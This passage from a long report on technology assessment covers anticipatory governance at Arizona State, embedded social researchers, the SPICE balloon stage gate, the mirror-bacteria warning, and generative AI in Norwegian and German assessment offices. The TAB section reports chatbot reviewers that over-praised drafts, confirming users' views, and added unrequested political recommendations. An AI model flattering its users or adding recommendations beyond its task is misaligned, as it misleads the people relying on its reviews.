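The American science policy scholars Guston and Sarewitz (2002) wanted to connect such research more closely with laboratories. In *Real-time technology assessment*, they complained that parliamentary assessment had settled for advising society on how to respond to technologies that scientists had already developed. It usually needed a politician to start it, and it happened far from the research. They proposed that social and natural scientists work together from the outset, and that a small percentage of each research programme's budget fund this work. Their method has four components, which should run at the same time and inform one another.

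In analogical case studies, researchers draw lessons from earlier technologies. Someone assessing artificial cells could compare them with organ transplants and medical implants, or with genetically modified organisms, which the public received differently in medicine and in farming. Such comparisons suggest what to watch for, but they cannot show that the new technology will follow the same course.

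Research programme mapping shows who is working on what. Assessors search the scientific literature by computer, interview researchers, and ask them to criticise the resulting maps. This resembles horizon scanning, and machine reading would probably speed it up more than the other three components.

For communication and early warning, assessors use surveys and analysis of news coverage to track what the public knows and feels. Guston and Sarewitz give the example of tiny crystals that engineers might release into the air to trap pollutants. People would probably worry about breathing them in, and developers should learn this before they commit themselves. The warning is therefore largely about public opposition, which can be a poor guide to physical danger.

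In the last component, technology assessment and choice, assessors first write a scenario of a technology's effects with a laboratory's help. Researchers and lay people discuss it and develop alternatives. The assessors then record whether the researchers change their questions or methods, and whether events end up closer to one of the alternatives than to the original scenario. Guston and Sarewitz present this as a way to test whether deliberation leads researchers to reduce undesirable effects. A fair test would also need a comparison with similar laboratories that held no such discussions, because researchers often change their plans anyway.

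They argue that none of this requires accurate prediction. Nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, but building codes and emergency plans still limit the damage. Central banks change interest rates in small steps and watch the effects. This advice is good when mistakes show up early and people can correct them, but it is much less helpful for dangerous knowledge, where the Collingridge dilemma is at its worst.

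### The Arizona centre

In 2003 Congress passed a law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The law set up research on the field's social dimensions, required large nanotechnology centres to address them, and called for public input and the integration of social concerns into research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend about $13 million on one centre for this work but divided the money between two. Arizona State University received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara $5 million, for 2005 to 2010. Together they had about $2.2 million a year, roughly 0.5% of federal nanotechnology spending in 2001.

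Guston, who directed the Arizona centre, writes in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2010) that the smaller award made the centre drop two of its four planned themes, one of them environmental health and safety. The centre thus lost the theme closest to physical hazards before it opened, for a purely financial reason.

Its aim was anticipatory governance, which Guston defines as a capacity, spread through society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". It combined three activities:

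- For foresight, staff wrote short scenes about possible future products, had scientists check them for technical errors, and ran scenario workshops. After one workshop, a group developing a device to detect disease before symptoms appear changed the focus of its research.
- For engagement, the centre held a national citizens' forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement in 2008. It followed the Danish consensus conference but took place in six locations across the country.
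- For integration, social researchers worked inside laboratories, and science students studied the social side of their own projects.

Guston argues that each activity depends on the others, because citizens need scenarios to discuss, scenario writers need to know what laboratories are doing, and scientists need to know what the public values.

Some of the centre's findings would have been useful to a safety regulator. CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* (2012) states that research on the health and environmental safety of nanomaterials was growing quickly but still orders of magnitude smaller than nanotechnology research as a whole. There were also gaps between the medical and environmental branches of the safety research. A survey of 363 highly cited nanotechnology researchers found that most supported national or international regulation.

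The centre named the validation of anticipatory governance, its own method, as its major conceptual achievement. The other achievements in its summary are mainly studies, polls, courses and partnerships. These have value, but they are not cases of a funder or regulator changing a decision. In *Technology Assessment in the USA*, Sadowski and Guston later acknowledged that university centres tend to be further from policymakers than think tanks are. The paper also observes that nobody coordinates what the various American assessors study or ensures that it has any effect.

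### Social researchers beside scientists

The strongest evidence that such programmes can change research comes from a linked project led by Erik Fisher, also at Arizona State. Fisher had spent 33 months in an engineering laboratory and wanted to know whether a shorter visit could work elsewhere. NSF paid $543,030 for the project between 2009 and 2014, according to the Arizona Board of Regents' *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*.

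The plan was for ten doctoral students to visit two laboratories each, ideally for 12 weeks. At regular meetings, student and scientist used a set of questions, which Fisher called a protocol, to examine a decision the scientist was facing. They discussed the scientist's goal, the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and whom the work might affect. Scientists often began by denying that they made any decisions. The students could not require the scientists to change anything.

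The project eventually covered 30 studies in 13 countries. According to Fisher's final report, which the grants database Grantome republishes, 93% of the studies found that scientists came to see their work differently, 83% found more deliberation about values, and 66% found practical changes in procedures or research directions. The students were free to ignore the protocol, so Fisher could compare studies that used it with studies that didn't. His percentages imply the following numbers of studies.

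| Use of the protocol | Studies | Studies with practical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks because the students chose whether to use the protocol, and they may have used it most where scientists were already cooperative. The students also recorded the results, and regular interviews about decisions give an observer more chances to notice a change. Fisher reports no comparison with laboratories that had no visitor.

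Individual cases give a better idea of what "practical changes" meant. Fisher and Guston (2012), in *STIR*, describe a laboratory where several people began wearing lab coats again after a student asked about safety during a presentation. A researcher studying whether nanoparticles from dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet cycle to the dry one and got more revealing results. Another first called the discussions a waste of time, but later stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and held a meeting on whether they were hazardous waste, a question the group could not settle. Some changes simply helped the science, as when one laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours.

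These changes were improvements, and the waste case shows how an outsider can expose a gap in the rules that nobody had noticed. But none of the changes involved giving up an experiment because its result might be dangerous. A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that only some of the changes had lasted, and thought these were the ones that suited the student's own research motives.

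### Is anticipation different from prediction?

Critics of ELSI research have long complained about "speculative ethics", in which scholars exaggerate possible harms and so mislead the public or provoke a backlash against useful research. Nanotechnology was an obvious target for this criticism. In 2000 the computer entrepreneur Bill Joy warned that machines that copy themselves could cause disaster, and a quarter of a century later nobody has built the kind he feared. Guston and Sarewitz declined to judge whether Joy's fears or the government's promises were closer to the truth.

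Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He traces the word "anticipation" to Latin roots that mean taking something into possession beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". In his view, an assessor should offer several plausible futures for discussion without predicting which one will happen. He hopes that a society that has practised thinking about these futures will respond better to whatever comes.

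The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks that this still asks for too much knowledge of the future. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he accepts that firefighters should train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear power station, because both exist and similar accidents have happened before. But a new technology that transforms the world will also change the people in it, he argues, so judging that world by present values is paternalistic. He adds that looking too hard at imagined futures can hide what is already happening. Assessors who expected new inventions to decide the future of energy overlooked fracking, which was an old idea. He would let people debate imagined worlds as proposals, but not as forecasts.

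Guston replies, in a passage Nordmann quotes, that an "ethical ostrich" who hides from the future may help to perpetuate present injustices. Guston and Nordmann are closer than this reply suggests, since both want societies to prepare for surprises and both distrust confident forecasts. Nordmann's distinction is useful for research hazards because many of them arise in the world as it is. Laboratories have leaked viruses, and states have built biological weapons. An assessor can study those routes to harm without imagining a transformed society.

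The more serious problem for a funder is that plausibility is not enough to base a decision on. A list of plausible outcomes can reveal a danger that everyone had missed, but almost any experiment could plausibly lead to disaster, so the funder still needs a probability. Guston suggested that plausibility might complement probability, or even replace it, in comparing visions of the future. If it replaced probability, outsiders could not score the assessor, because a scenario cannot turn out to be wrong if nobody said it would happen. The Arizona centre's method therefore produces no record of accuracy to examine.

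### Dependence, power and money

Unlike a stage-gate panel, neither the ELSI programme nor the Arizona centre could stop an experiment. Guston answers that licences, liability rules, standards and codes of conduct lie between the extremes of "doing" and "banning". Fisher and Guston report that some scientists were wary at first because they expected visitors to enforce unhelpful ideas about ethics. A visitor with the power to close a project might therefore never have been admitted. Voluntary influence worked for lab coats and waste, but a scientist whose career depends on a dangerous result has much more reason to refuse.

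Defenders also answer the charge of dependence by comparing ELSI with the independent commissions and agency panels that previously oversaw the ethics of American biomedical research. A grants programme is open to any scholar with a good proposal and keeps up with the science continuously, whereas a commission often disbands after publishing its report. Open grants protect individual scholars better than they protect the programme, as the dispute of 1996 showed, and they do little for subjects the sponsor does not want to fund. Dolan and colleagues suspect that a new review of ELSI grants might find gaps in research critical of genome science.

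The two programmes differed most in how secure their funding was. *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, from ASU News, reports that NSF renewed the Arizona centre's grant for five years. NSF's support ended in 2016, and Bell's *Final Gathering of the Center for Nanotechnology in Society* reports on a closing event that May. UC Santa Barbara closed its centre after 11 years. Federal nanotechnology research continued without them. The 2003 law called for social research but gave it no fixed percentage, so the centres lasted only as long as their grants. The genome institute's programme continued after the Human Genome Project ended because Congress had tied it to the budget of a permanent institute. The Department of Energy, which had made its own commitment, eventually closed its smaller programme.

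*Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (Guston, 2014) claims only that the approach can help bend science and technology "toward humane ends". Some of the centre's people and ideas outlasted it. *Amplifying the call for anticipatory governance* (Nelson, Selin and colleagues, 2021) lists a grant from the genome institute, so the genome programme's protected money now supports researchers from the nanotechnology programme that closed.

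### The position in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the 5% rule still reserves a share of the genome institute's budget for ELSI, but that share shrinks if the budget does. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's funding by about 40% and merging its 27 institutes and centres into eight. Senate appropriators rejected the plan that July, and Congress kept NIH's funding roughly level for fiscal 2026. If the cut had gone through, ELSI's funding could have fallen in proportion without a vote on the programme itself.

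European funders copied the American model and then broadened it. The Netherlands earmarked 4% of a €189 million genomics programme for social research in 2001. From 2014 to 2020 the EU promoted "responsible research and innovation" across its main research programme, Horizon 2020, through a separate sub-programme on science and society. Its successor, Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), has no equivalent sub-programme, and social researchers instead join projects in other fields when a call for proposals asks for them. The European Commission also reviews the ethics of research proposals and can reject a proposal or end a project that fails this review. The Arizona researchers had no such power, but the Commission's reviewers mostly check whether a project follows rules on human participants, animals, personal data and similar matters, and do not forecast where a field of research may lead.

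## Two projects assessed before they went ahead: a geoengineering balloon test and mirror bacteria

Two assessments outside the genome and nanotechnology programmes came early enough to stop research before it started. In Britain, a funder's panel delayed a test of equipment for cooling the planet, and the researchers later cancelled it. In 2024, biologists who had hoped to build mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist, concluded that nobody should build them.

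### SPICE and its five criteria

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two because the particles they send high into the atmosphere reflect sunlight. Researchers at four British universities investigated whether people could imitate this effect in a project called Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the project aimed to evaluate different particles, test a way of delivering them, and model the effects of a larger release.

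In the delivery test, a helium balloon would hold up a one-kilometre hose while the team pumped water through it. The test could not have changed the climate. The engineers wanted to learn how a balloon and its tether move in the wind, to improve their computer models of a much taller version.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the project's main funder, made the test subject to a stage gate, a point at which work stops until a panel decides that set conditions have been met. The laboratory work and modelling could continue meanwhile. In June 2011 an independent panel, chaired by the social scientist Phil Macnaghten, judged the team's plans against five criteria.

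| What the team had to show | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| It had identified the risks of the test and could keep them acceptable | Met |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Met |
| It would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| It had described possible applications and impacts, and would keep them under review | More work needed |
| It had ways to learn the views of the public and interested groups | More work needed |

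The panel accepted that the hose was safe but had doubts about what the test might lead to. A working delivery system could eventually alter the weather in countries that had no say, and the prospect of one might weaken efforts to cut emissions. Jessica Wan, a climate scientist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, says in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) that the worry about emissions had long made geoengineering "pretty taboo". An ordinary safety review would have approved the test without considering either problem.

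### Why the test never took place

The team had planned to fly the balloon in mid-October 2011 from an air base in Norfolk, but the test was put on hold in late September. That week, environmental groups led by the ETC Group, which had also campaigned against nanotechnology, wrote to the climate minister, Chris Huhne. *SPICE put on ice* (2011) reports that their two main objections were that the test violated an international decision against large-scale geoengineering trials and that it would weaken Britain's position in climate negotiations. The first objection was weak, because a test with one kilometre of hose was hardly large-scale. The letter may have affected the timing of the delay, but the panel had already asked for more work three months earlier.

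Matthew Watson, the project's leader, announced the cancellation in May 2012. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *Canceled*, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment" but that a field trial was "somewhat premature" while there were no agreed rules for such research. He stressed that these were his own views.

His other reason was a patent application for the delivery technology. Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop where SPICE began, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the team, had filed it before anyone proposed the project. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* reports that the funders knew of the possible conflict of interest before they awarded the £1.6 million grant, but that some team members learned the details much later. Nobody accused the applicants of acting improperly, but the application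 changed how the public project looked, because two people connected with it stood to own part of a technology that might affect the whole world.

The stage gate was only partly responsible for the test's cancellation. The panel did not itself cancel the test, and none of its five criteria mentioned patents, although the funders already had the information about them. The team also could not fix the lack of international rules. But without a delay, the balloon would probably have flown in October 2011, seven months before Watson's announcement. The panel's delay gave the other problems time to affect the decision. It also made the test less useful, because the team needed the results for models it had to finish before the grant ran out.

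The cancellation also applied only to the balloon trial. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that SPICE continued with laboratory experiments and computer simulations, so the cancellation did little for people who were worried about the knowledge itself rather than the hose.

### From a stage gate to a framework

Macnaghten, Jack Stilgoe and Richard Owen drew on the episode for a framework for responsible innovation, published in 2013. It has much in common with the anticipatory governance practised in Arizona. The University of Exeter's *Responsible innovation* describes four capacities that Owen wanted research to develop: anticipating wider impacts, reflecting on one's own purposes and motives, deliberating with the public and interested groups, and changing direction in response. REF's *Governing science and technology responsibly* traces some of these ideas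 to an earlier project called DEEPEN, so the balloon project tested the framework as well as informing it. Both accounts come from universities describing their own influence.

British research councils adopted a version known as AREA, for anticipate, reflect, engage and act. It reaches far more projects than a stage gate could, but it is mainly a set of questions for researchers to work through. The SPICE team had to answer similar questions before it could fly its balloon, but a scientist who gives weak answers under AREA does not usually face a panel that can delay the next experiment.

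Britain has since returned to outdoor tests. In May 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, announced grants for a programme called Exploring Climate Cooling, including some for small outdoor experiments. Before each experiment, researchers must publish an assessment of its environmental effects and consult people nearby, and a committee of outside experts advises on oversight. These conditions cover physical risks and local opinion, as several of EPSRC's criteria did. ARIA sponsors both the experiments and their oversight.

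The agency addresses the larger question of who would control a working technology mainly by funding research on that question. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies, led by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, of how governments might negotiate over using such technology. In these studies, politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to outweigh concern for the climate, and negotiators often overlooked scientific experts. In November 2026, fourteen years after Watson called a trial premature, the agency acknowledged that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use climate cooling. Its £56.8 million programme went ahead without the rules Watson had wanted.

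### How a suspicion about mirror bacteria became a report

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but living things use only one form of each. Proteins are made from left-handed building blocks and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell with all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it.

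In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that the participants hoped mirror bacteria would help them learn about the origin of life and make longer-lasting drugs. The foundation and public bodies in China and Germany funded early work. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended the meeting, recalled that there was "not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room".

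Chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out in 1992 that natural life might have no defence against escaped mirror organisms, and Wired magazine raised the possibility again in 2010. Biologists did not seriously investigate the danger, because the organisms seemed so far off.

The later investigation began at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, when someone on its biosecurity staff suggested mirror life. In 2019 the organisation started paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for work that included the subject. Esvelt grew worried but was not an expert in all the relevant fields. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists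 he consulted could find one.

By late 2023 this had become an organised inquiry, whose members asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first saw no problem, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier steps by which the body detects an infection. Glass also started out sceptical, but came to fear that his own work of the past 20 years might help cause a catastrophe.

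The results appeared in Science in December 2024, with a separate 299-page technical report (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*). Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak chaired the working group. A core team of six drafted the article, all 38 authors commented on it, and 19 of them contributed to the technical report. Before publication, members briefed the White House, American science agencies, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments.

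Private donors funded the inquiry. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave money and staff time. It also contributed to the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a new non-profit that supported the group, as did the Packard and Moore foundations and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison. A funder that looks for catastrophic risks may be too ready to find them, and here its employees took part in the inquiry and helped to persuade other scientists. But several authors were warning against research they had wanted to do, which makes their warning more convincing than one from a campaign group. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that they included recipients of a $3 million grant from 2019 to design and build mirror cells.

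### The group's argument

Immune systems recognise many invaders by the handedness of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants without triggering a proper defence. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might also fail to attack them. The group feared that mirror bacteria could therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of species. It thought drugs and other countermeasures might protect some places but could not reverse the spread.

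The group did not think laboratory safeguards were enough, because accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories and other people could repeat the work without the safeguards. It recommended that nobody be allowed to pursue mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to pay for the work, and that governments consider controls on a few of the steps towards creating them. It said research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce, should continue without new restrictions.

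Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability of disaster. Their recommendation did not depend on a precise estimate, because they thought researchers could get most of the benefits in other ways. As an invented example, suppose that building mirror bacteria would save 10,000 lives that no other method could save, and that a release would kill all eight billion people. Building them would then kill more people than it saved, on average, if it raised the chance of a release by more than one in 800,000. An opponent of the recommendation would need to be extremely confident that the added risk was smaller than that.

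The same arithmetic could justify stopping almost any experiment, because a critic can imagine many of them causing extinction and assign that a one-in-a-million chance. The group went further by describing a specific way the harm could happen, and specialists in each part of it had tried to find the flaw. An assessor that skipped this work and relied on the size of the disaster would soon object to most biology research.

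### Objections from other scientists

Many of the doubts are about feasibility. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell, made a similar point in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) and added that nobody knows how such organisms would behave in practice. The group itself estimated that the ability to make them was at least ten years away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a range of 10 to 50 years.

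This is a good reason not to panic, but a weak argument against an early ban on creating mirror bacteria themselves. A funder loses nothing by refusing to pay for them if they are impossible, and if they are only difficult, refusing is easiest now, before careers and companies depend on them.

A more direct challenge is that the organisms might be harmless. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" against natural bacteria. Other critics note that some sugars occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in disease-causing microbes, and that the immune system recognises both. The group had considered the disadvantage in finding food but thought freedom from predators might outweigh it. Experiments with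 individual mirror molecules could reduce the uncertainty about immunity, but nobody can settle the matter by building the organism.

The most practically important dispute is over where the research should stop. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who shared the 2019 grant, would stop short of making a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make useful medicines more efficiently, and considers them far from a living cell. Banning them would mean giving up that possible benefit, so the calculation above no longer gives an easy answer.

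Another question is who should decide. The 38 authors were scientists and biosecurity specialists who had come to agree, and the experts who tested the hypothesis were largely people they knew. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes a meeting in Washington that October which added biosafety officers, ethicists and congressional staff, but they too were professionals. No lay panel like Denmark's had weighed the benefits against the risks before the 38 authors announced their conclusion.

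### What institutions did by late 2026

Funders acted first. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports similar commitments from several other American funders. Britain's main public research funder, UKRI, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

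UNESCO then recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). In its brief, quoted by the United Nations University, the board called the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high". An adviser to GESDA, a Geneva foundation, told a meeting that he or she favoured a few narrow red lines over a sweeping global framework, according to the foundation's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

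In the United States, the National Academies held a workshop on the science, the benefits and possible rules. A separate Academies study, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), covered the safety of artificial cells more broadly, and its authors briefed Congress in April.

These endorsements are not all independent. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which had supported the original warning, requested the Academies' workshop, and most of the other bodies started from the same technical report. The endorsements are also recommendations and funding policies, not laws. Members of the group have argued in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments need durable rules, since a funder's refusal does not stop a hostile state or anyone with other funding.

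Ireland reports that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although American, Chinese and European funders had supported such projects as recently as 2019. The warning is partly responsible, because some of the few people with the right skills publicly gave up the goal, but it probably didn't delay any project that was about to succeed. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* cites the technical report's view that, without the warning, ordinary scientific progress would probably have led to mirror life eventually. The forecast of disaster will remain untested unless someone creates a mirror organism despite the warning.

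### Why these assessments had effects

Each assessment addressed a specific decision. EPSRC had to decide whether a balloon could fly from Norfolk that autumn, and funders had to decide whether to fund efforts to create mirror bacteria. By contrast, Congress had no deadline for choosing among the options in the US Office's 1981 genetics report.

The people who received the advice could also follow it without needing anyone else to act. EPSRC controlled the money for the balloon test, and Watson's team could decline to carry it out. Adamala, Glass and their colleagues could refuse to work on mirror bacteria, an option no parliamentary office has. A Bundestag committee that wants to change a research programme, by contrast, has to pass a resolution and then wait for a ministry to act.

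Little of the research had begun, no company had sold a product, and few people would lose their jobs if it stopped. The German report on the SÄNGER space plane, which also changed a research programme, had the same advantages. The Danish decision not to fund gene technology in higher animals also came at the start of a programme, though an assessment probably did not cause it.

These conditions help but may not be enough. Both projects were easy to give up. SPICE lost one modest test and kept the rest of its grant, while mirror bacteria promised few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways. Neither had an industry or a defence ministry behind it, as missile defence did. A dangerous experiment that might also produce a valuable vaccine would be much harder to give up, and neither case shows how a funder would respond to an assessment of one.

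### Whether a standing office could have done the same

An assessment office could have staffed EPSRC's panel, and might have done better if it remembered what earlier panels had missed, such as patents. But the panel's advice mattered because EPSRC had made the test depend on it. An office outside EPSRC would have needed the same condition written into the grant before the researchers started.

Mirror bacteria would have been a harder case for the US Office. Few committee chairs would have asked it about organisms that did not exist, although its director could have ordered a small study like Carter's paper on missile defence. That study might have found the danger, but it is less likely that an office in Washington would have persuaded biologists to abandon a favourite project. The working group persuaded them partly because its members came from the same field and had wanted to create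 mirror bacteria themselves.

The group also had nearly six years between Open Philanthropy's first payments to Esvelt and publication, and no sponsor demanded a report each session. An office as oversubscribed as the German one could hardly have kept such a speculative question open for that long.

Adamala and colleagues want someone to review the controls regularly as science opens new routes to mirror life. A permanent body would be better at this than a volunteer group, which may lose interest, or the Dialogues Fund, which depends on donors who could change their priorities. The UN Scientific Advisory Board sets its own priorities on the Secretary-General's advice, so it could return to the subject without waiting for a government to ask. However, it took up mirror life only after the scientists had warned about it.

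Glass said that chemists did not know how far biologists had come in building cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. An AI system that read both literatures, and immunology as well, might have connected them years earlier. But the essential warning had been in Science since 1992, and it still took 30 years before a group of respected specialists were willing to spend months trying to prove it wrong, and to change their own plans when they failed.

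## Generative AI in technology assessment offices, and how well it forecasts

Assessment offices have begun to use AI to read across scientific literatures, which might have connected the separate work on mirror bacteria sooner. They have also tried using it to find experts, write scenarios and criticise drafts. So far they know more about whether their staff find it helpful than about whether its results are right. The better evidence on accuracy comes from researchers outside the offices, who have tested how well AI models predict the influence of scientific papers, the answers to yes-or-no questions about the future, and the course of epidemics and prices. None of these researchers tested whether a model can predict the harm a line of research would cause.

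### Thirty-five trials in Norway

The fullest account of an assessment office using AI in its own work is *Artificial intelligence in technology assessment*, published by the Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises Norway's parliament. It describes a project that began with a workshop for the directors of European assessment offices on Svalbard in May 2024, followed by systematic testing in spring 2025. Staff used assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at every stage of an assessment project, from spotting trends and choosing a method to writing and publicising the report, and logged what happened.

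The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Artificial intelligence in knowledge work* (May 2026) covers 35 tasks in which AI had been used by autumn 2025, including expert and stakeholder mapping, horizon scanning, scenario development and virtual expert groups (simulated panels of specialists). For each task, the project manager reported how AI seemed to affect the reliability, relevance and legitimacy of the work, and how much time it took. The first three criteria are close to the credibility, salience and legitimacy that Cash and colleagues proposed for scientific advice.

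At the Norwegian Board of Technology, AI was most useful for discussing ideas early in a project and for well-defined jobs such as summaries, translations and meeting notes. It improved productivity, relevance and overall quality less than the Board had expected. Nafstad and Berntsen describe a similar pattern in a separate pilot of an AI "knowledge assistant" in Norwegian ministries. The assistant helped most in the early phases of work and was weaker on precision and complex tasks.

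These results are useful but limited evidence, because the project managers were judging their own work and no second team did the same tasks without AI. A manager can notice when a model invents a source, but will probably not notice when it misses an important one. It will take years to find out whether the AI-assisted horizon scans picked out the right developments. The staff's disappointment is still fairly credible, since they had started with higher hopes and had no obvious reason to play down their own project. The Board calls its findings preliminary because they concern the models of 2025.

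### Trend analysis and chatbot reviewers in Germany

The German office, TAB, set up a working group on generative AI in spring 2024, and a data scientist joined the staff in February 2025. Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) see possible uses for generative AI in almost every phase of a study, in *Generative AI and parliamentary TA*. Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) describe two of the group's experiments in a later article with the same title, in the same series.

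In the first, staff looked for trends in infrastructure by analysing more than 1.2 million posts from social media and newspapers. They used topic modelling software to group texts on similar subjects, and a language model to summarise the groups. Other staff searched selected documents by hand. The automated search helped confirm the manual findings, revealed some gaps in them, and made it easier to see how developments were related. But it also produced false results, and the mix of sources was unbalanced, so staff spent a lot of time checking.

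No team of TAB's size could read 1.2 million posts, so this lets the office cover much more material. But social media and newspapers may not be good places to look for research hazards. A scan of public discussion mostly finds subjects people are already discussing, and journalists wrote little about mirror bacteria until scientists raised the alarm.

For the second experiment, TAB built three chatbots to review draft reports. One played a scientific advisory board, one a policy adviser, and one a "societal sounding board" that commented on whether a text was inclusive and easy to follow. In October 2025, staff from several European offices met in Bern and tried the chatbots on a report their network had written.

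The chatbots were good at finding repetition, hype, clumsy wording and possible bias. However, their reviews were incomplete, and they praised the successful parts of the report too much. Mehler and colleagues link this excessive praise to the tendency of language models to confirm a user's views. Some reviews also contained unrequested political recommendations, which are awkward for an assessment office. The staff in Bern disagreed about whether using the chatbots saved time or took extra time.

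A reviewing model that tends to agree with its user would seriously weaken an assessment of a research hazard. The assessment could appear to have been tested as hard as the warning about mirror bacteria was, when it had not. TAB's staff suggest using a panel of different chatbots, which might help if the chatbots disagree for good reasons, but probably not if they all run on the same model and miss the same problems.

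TAB has so far found no significant overall time savings from generative AI on complex tasks, because people with technical knowledge must check the results. It has saved time on translations, image descriptions and some intermediate steps of larger studies. In four early interviews, TAB employees said that their work had sped up somewhat, but that they also faced a growing volume of AI-written text, which they then needed AI tools to handle. They also saw their work shifting from writing towards selecting data and checking quality.

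### Rules that keep judgement with people

TAB (2025) set out its rules for generative AI in November 2025. Only people can be authors, and they take full responsibility for any AI output they use. They must check it against other sources and may never use AI as the only source for something they intend to publish. They must disclose in their reports which AI tools they used and for what. The rules also apply to outside experts whom TAB commissions.

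Three of the rules would affect an AI-based assessor directly:

- Staff may not let AI make decisions automatically, for example in evaluating expert opinions, proposals or reports. They may use it only for parts of an evaluation that do not concern the substance, such as background research.
- For the time being, staff may not use AI tools that log into personal, password-protected services to carry out tasks for them.
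- Staff may enter confidential material only into tools that comply with European data protection law, do not keep the data for long and do not use it for training.

Under the first rule, an AI system could gather papers about a proposed virus experiment but not score how dangerous it is. The second rule excludes some agents that could do most of an assessor's searching. The third rule is sensible for any office and essential for one that handles unpublished results about dangerous pathogens.

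These rules reflect a concern about quality that *Generative AI in policy-oriented technology assessment* (Jahnel, Nentwich and colleagues, 2025) works out in more detail. The paper, written by researchers from German and Austrian institutions that advise parliaments, examines whether work done with AI can still be credible, salient and legitimate. Language models can invent content, and nobody can exactly reproduce or formally explain their output, which makes a report harder for outsiders to check. But models could help make reports more salient by tracking what parliamentary committees are discussing and keeping literature reviews up to date.

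That paper's warning not to expect abstraction or logical problem-solving from language models dated quickly, as later models have shown they can do both. Eppler and Heil (2025), in *Generative KI für TA*, argue that the structural risks of using generative AI in technology assessment remain even as the models improve. Their argument is less convincing for invented sources, which should become rarer with better models, than for two other risks that Riousset and colleagues raise, a narrower range of perspectives and dependence on commercial suppliers. Neither of those would disappear if the models stopped making mistakes. If every office used the same two or three models, their reports might even become more alike as the models improved, because staff would have less reason to question the output.

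### Predicting which papers inventors will use

An assessor that could predict early which research will lead to new technology could examine that research first. Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, tested whether language models can make this prediction, using 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015. They measured a paper's technological impact by the number of patents that cited it, and every paper had at least ten years to be cited.

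Tao and colleagues had three models, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Flash, score each paper based on its title, abstract and details such as authors, year and funding. One set of scores rated five features that might make a paper useful to inventors, including how easy its method would be to put into practice and reuse. Other scores directly estimated the paper's impact, for example ten years after publication. Each model scored every paper three times, and the researchers used the averages.

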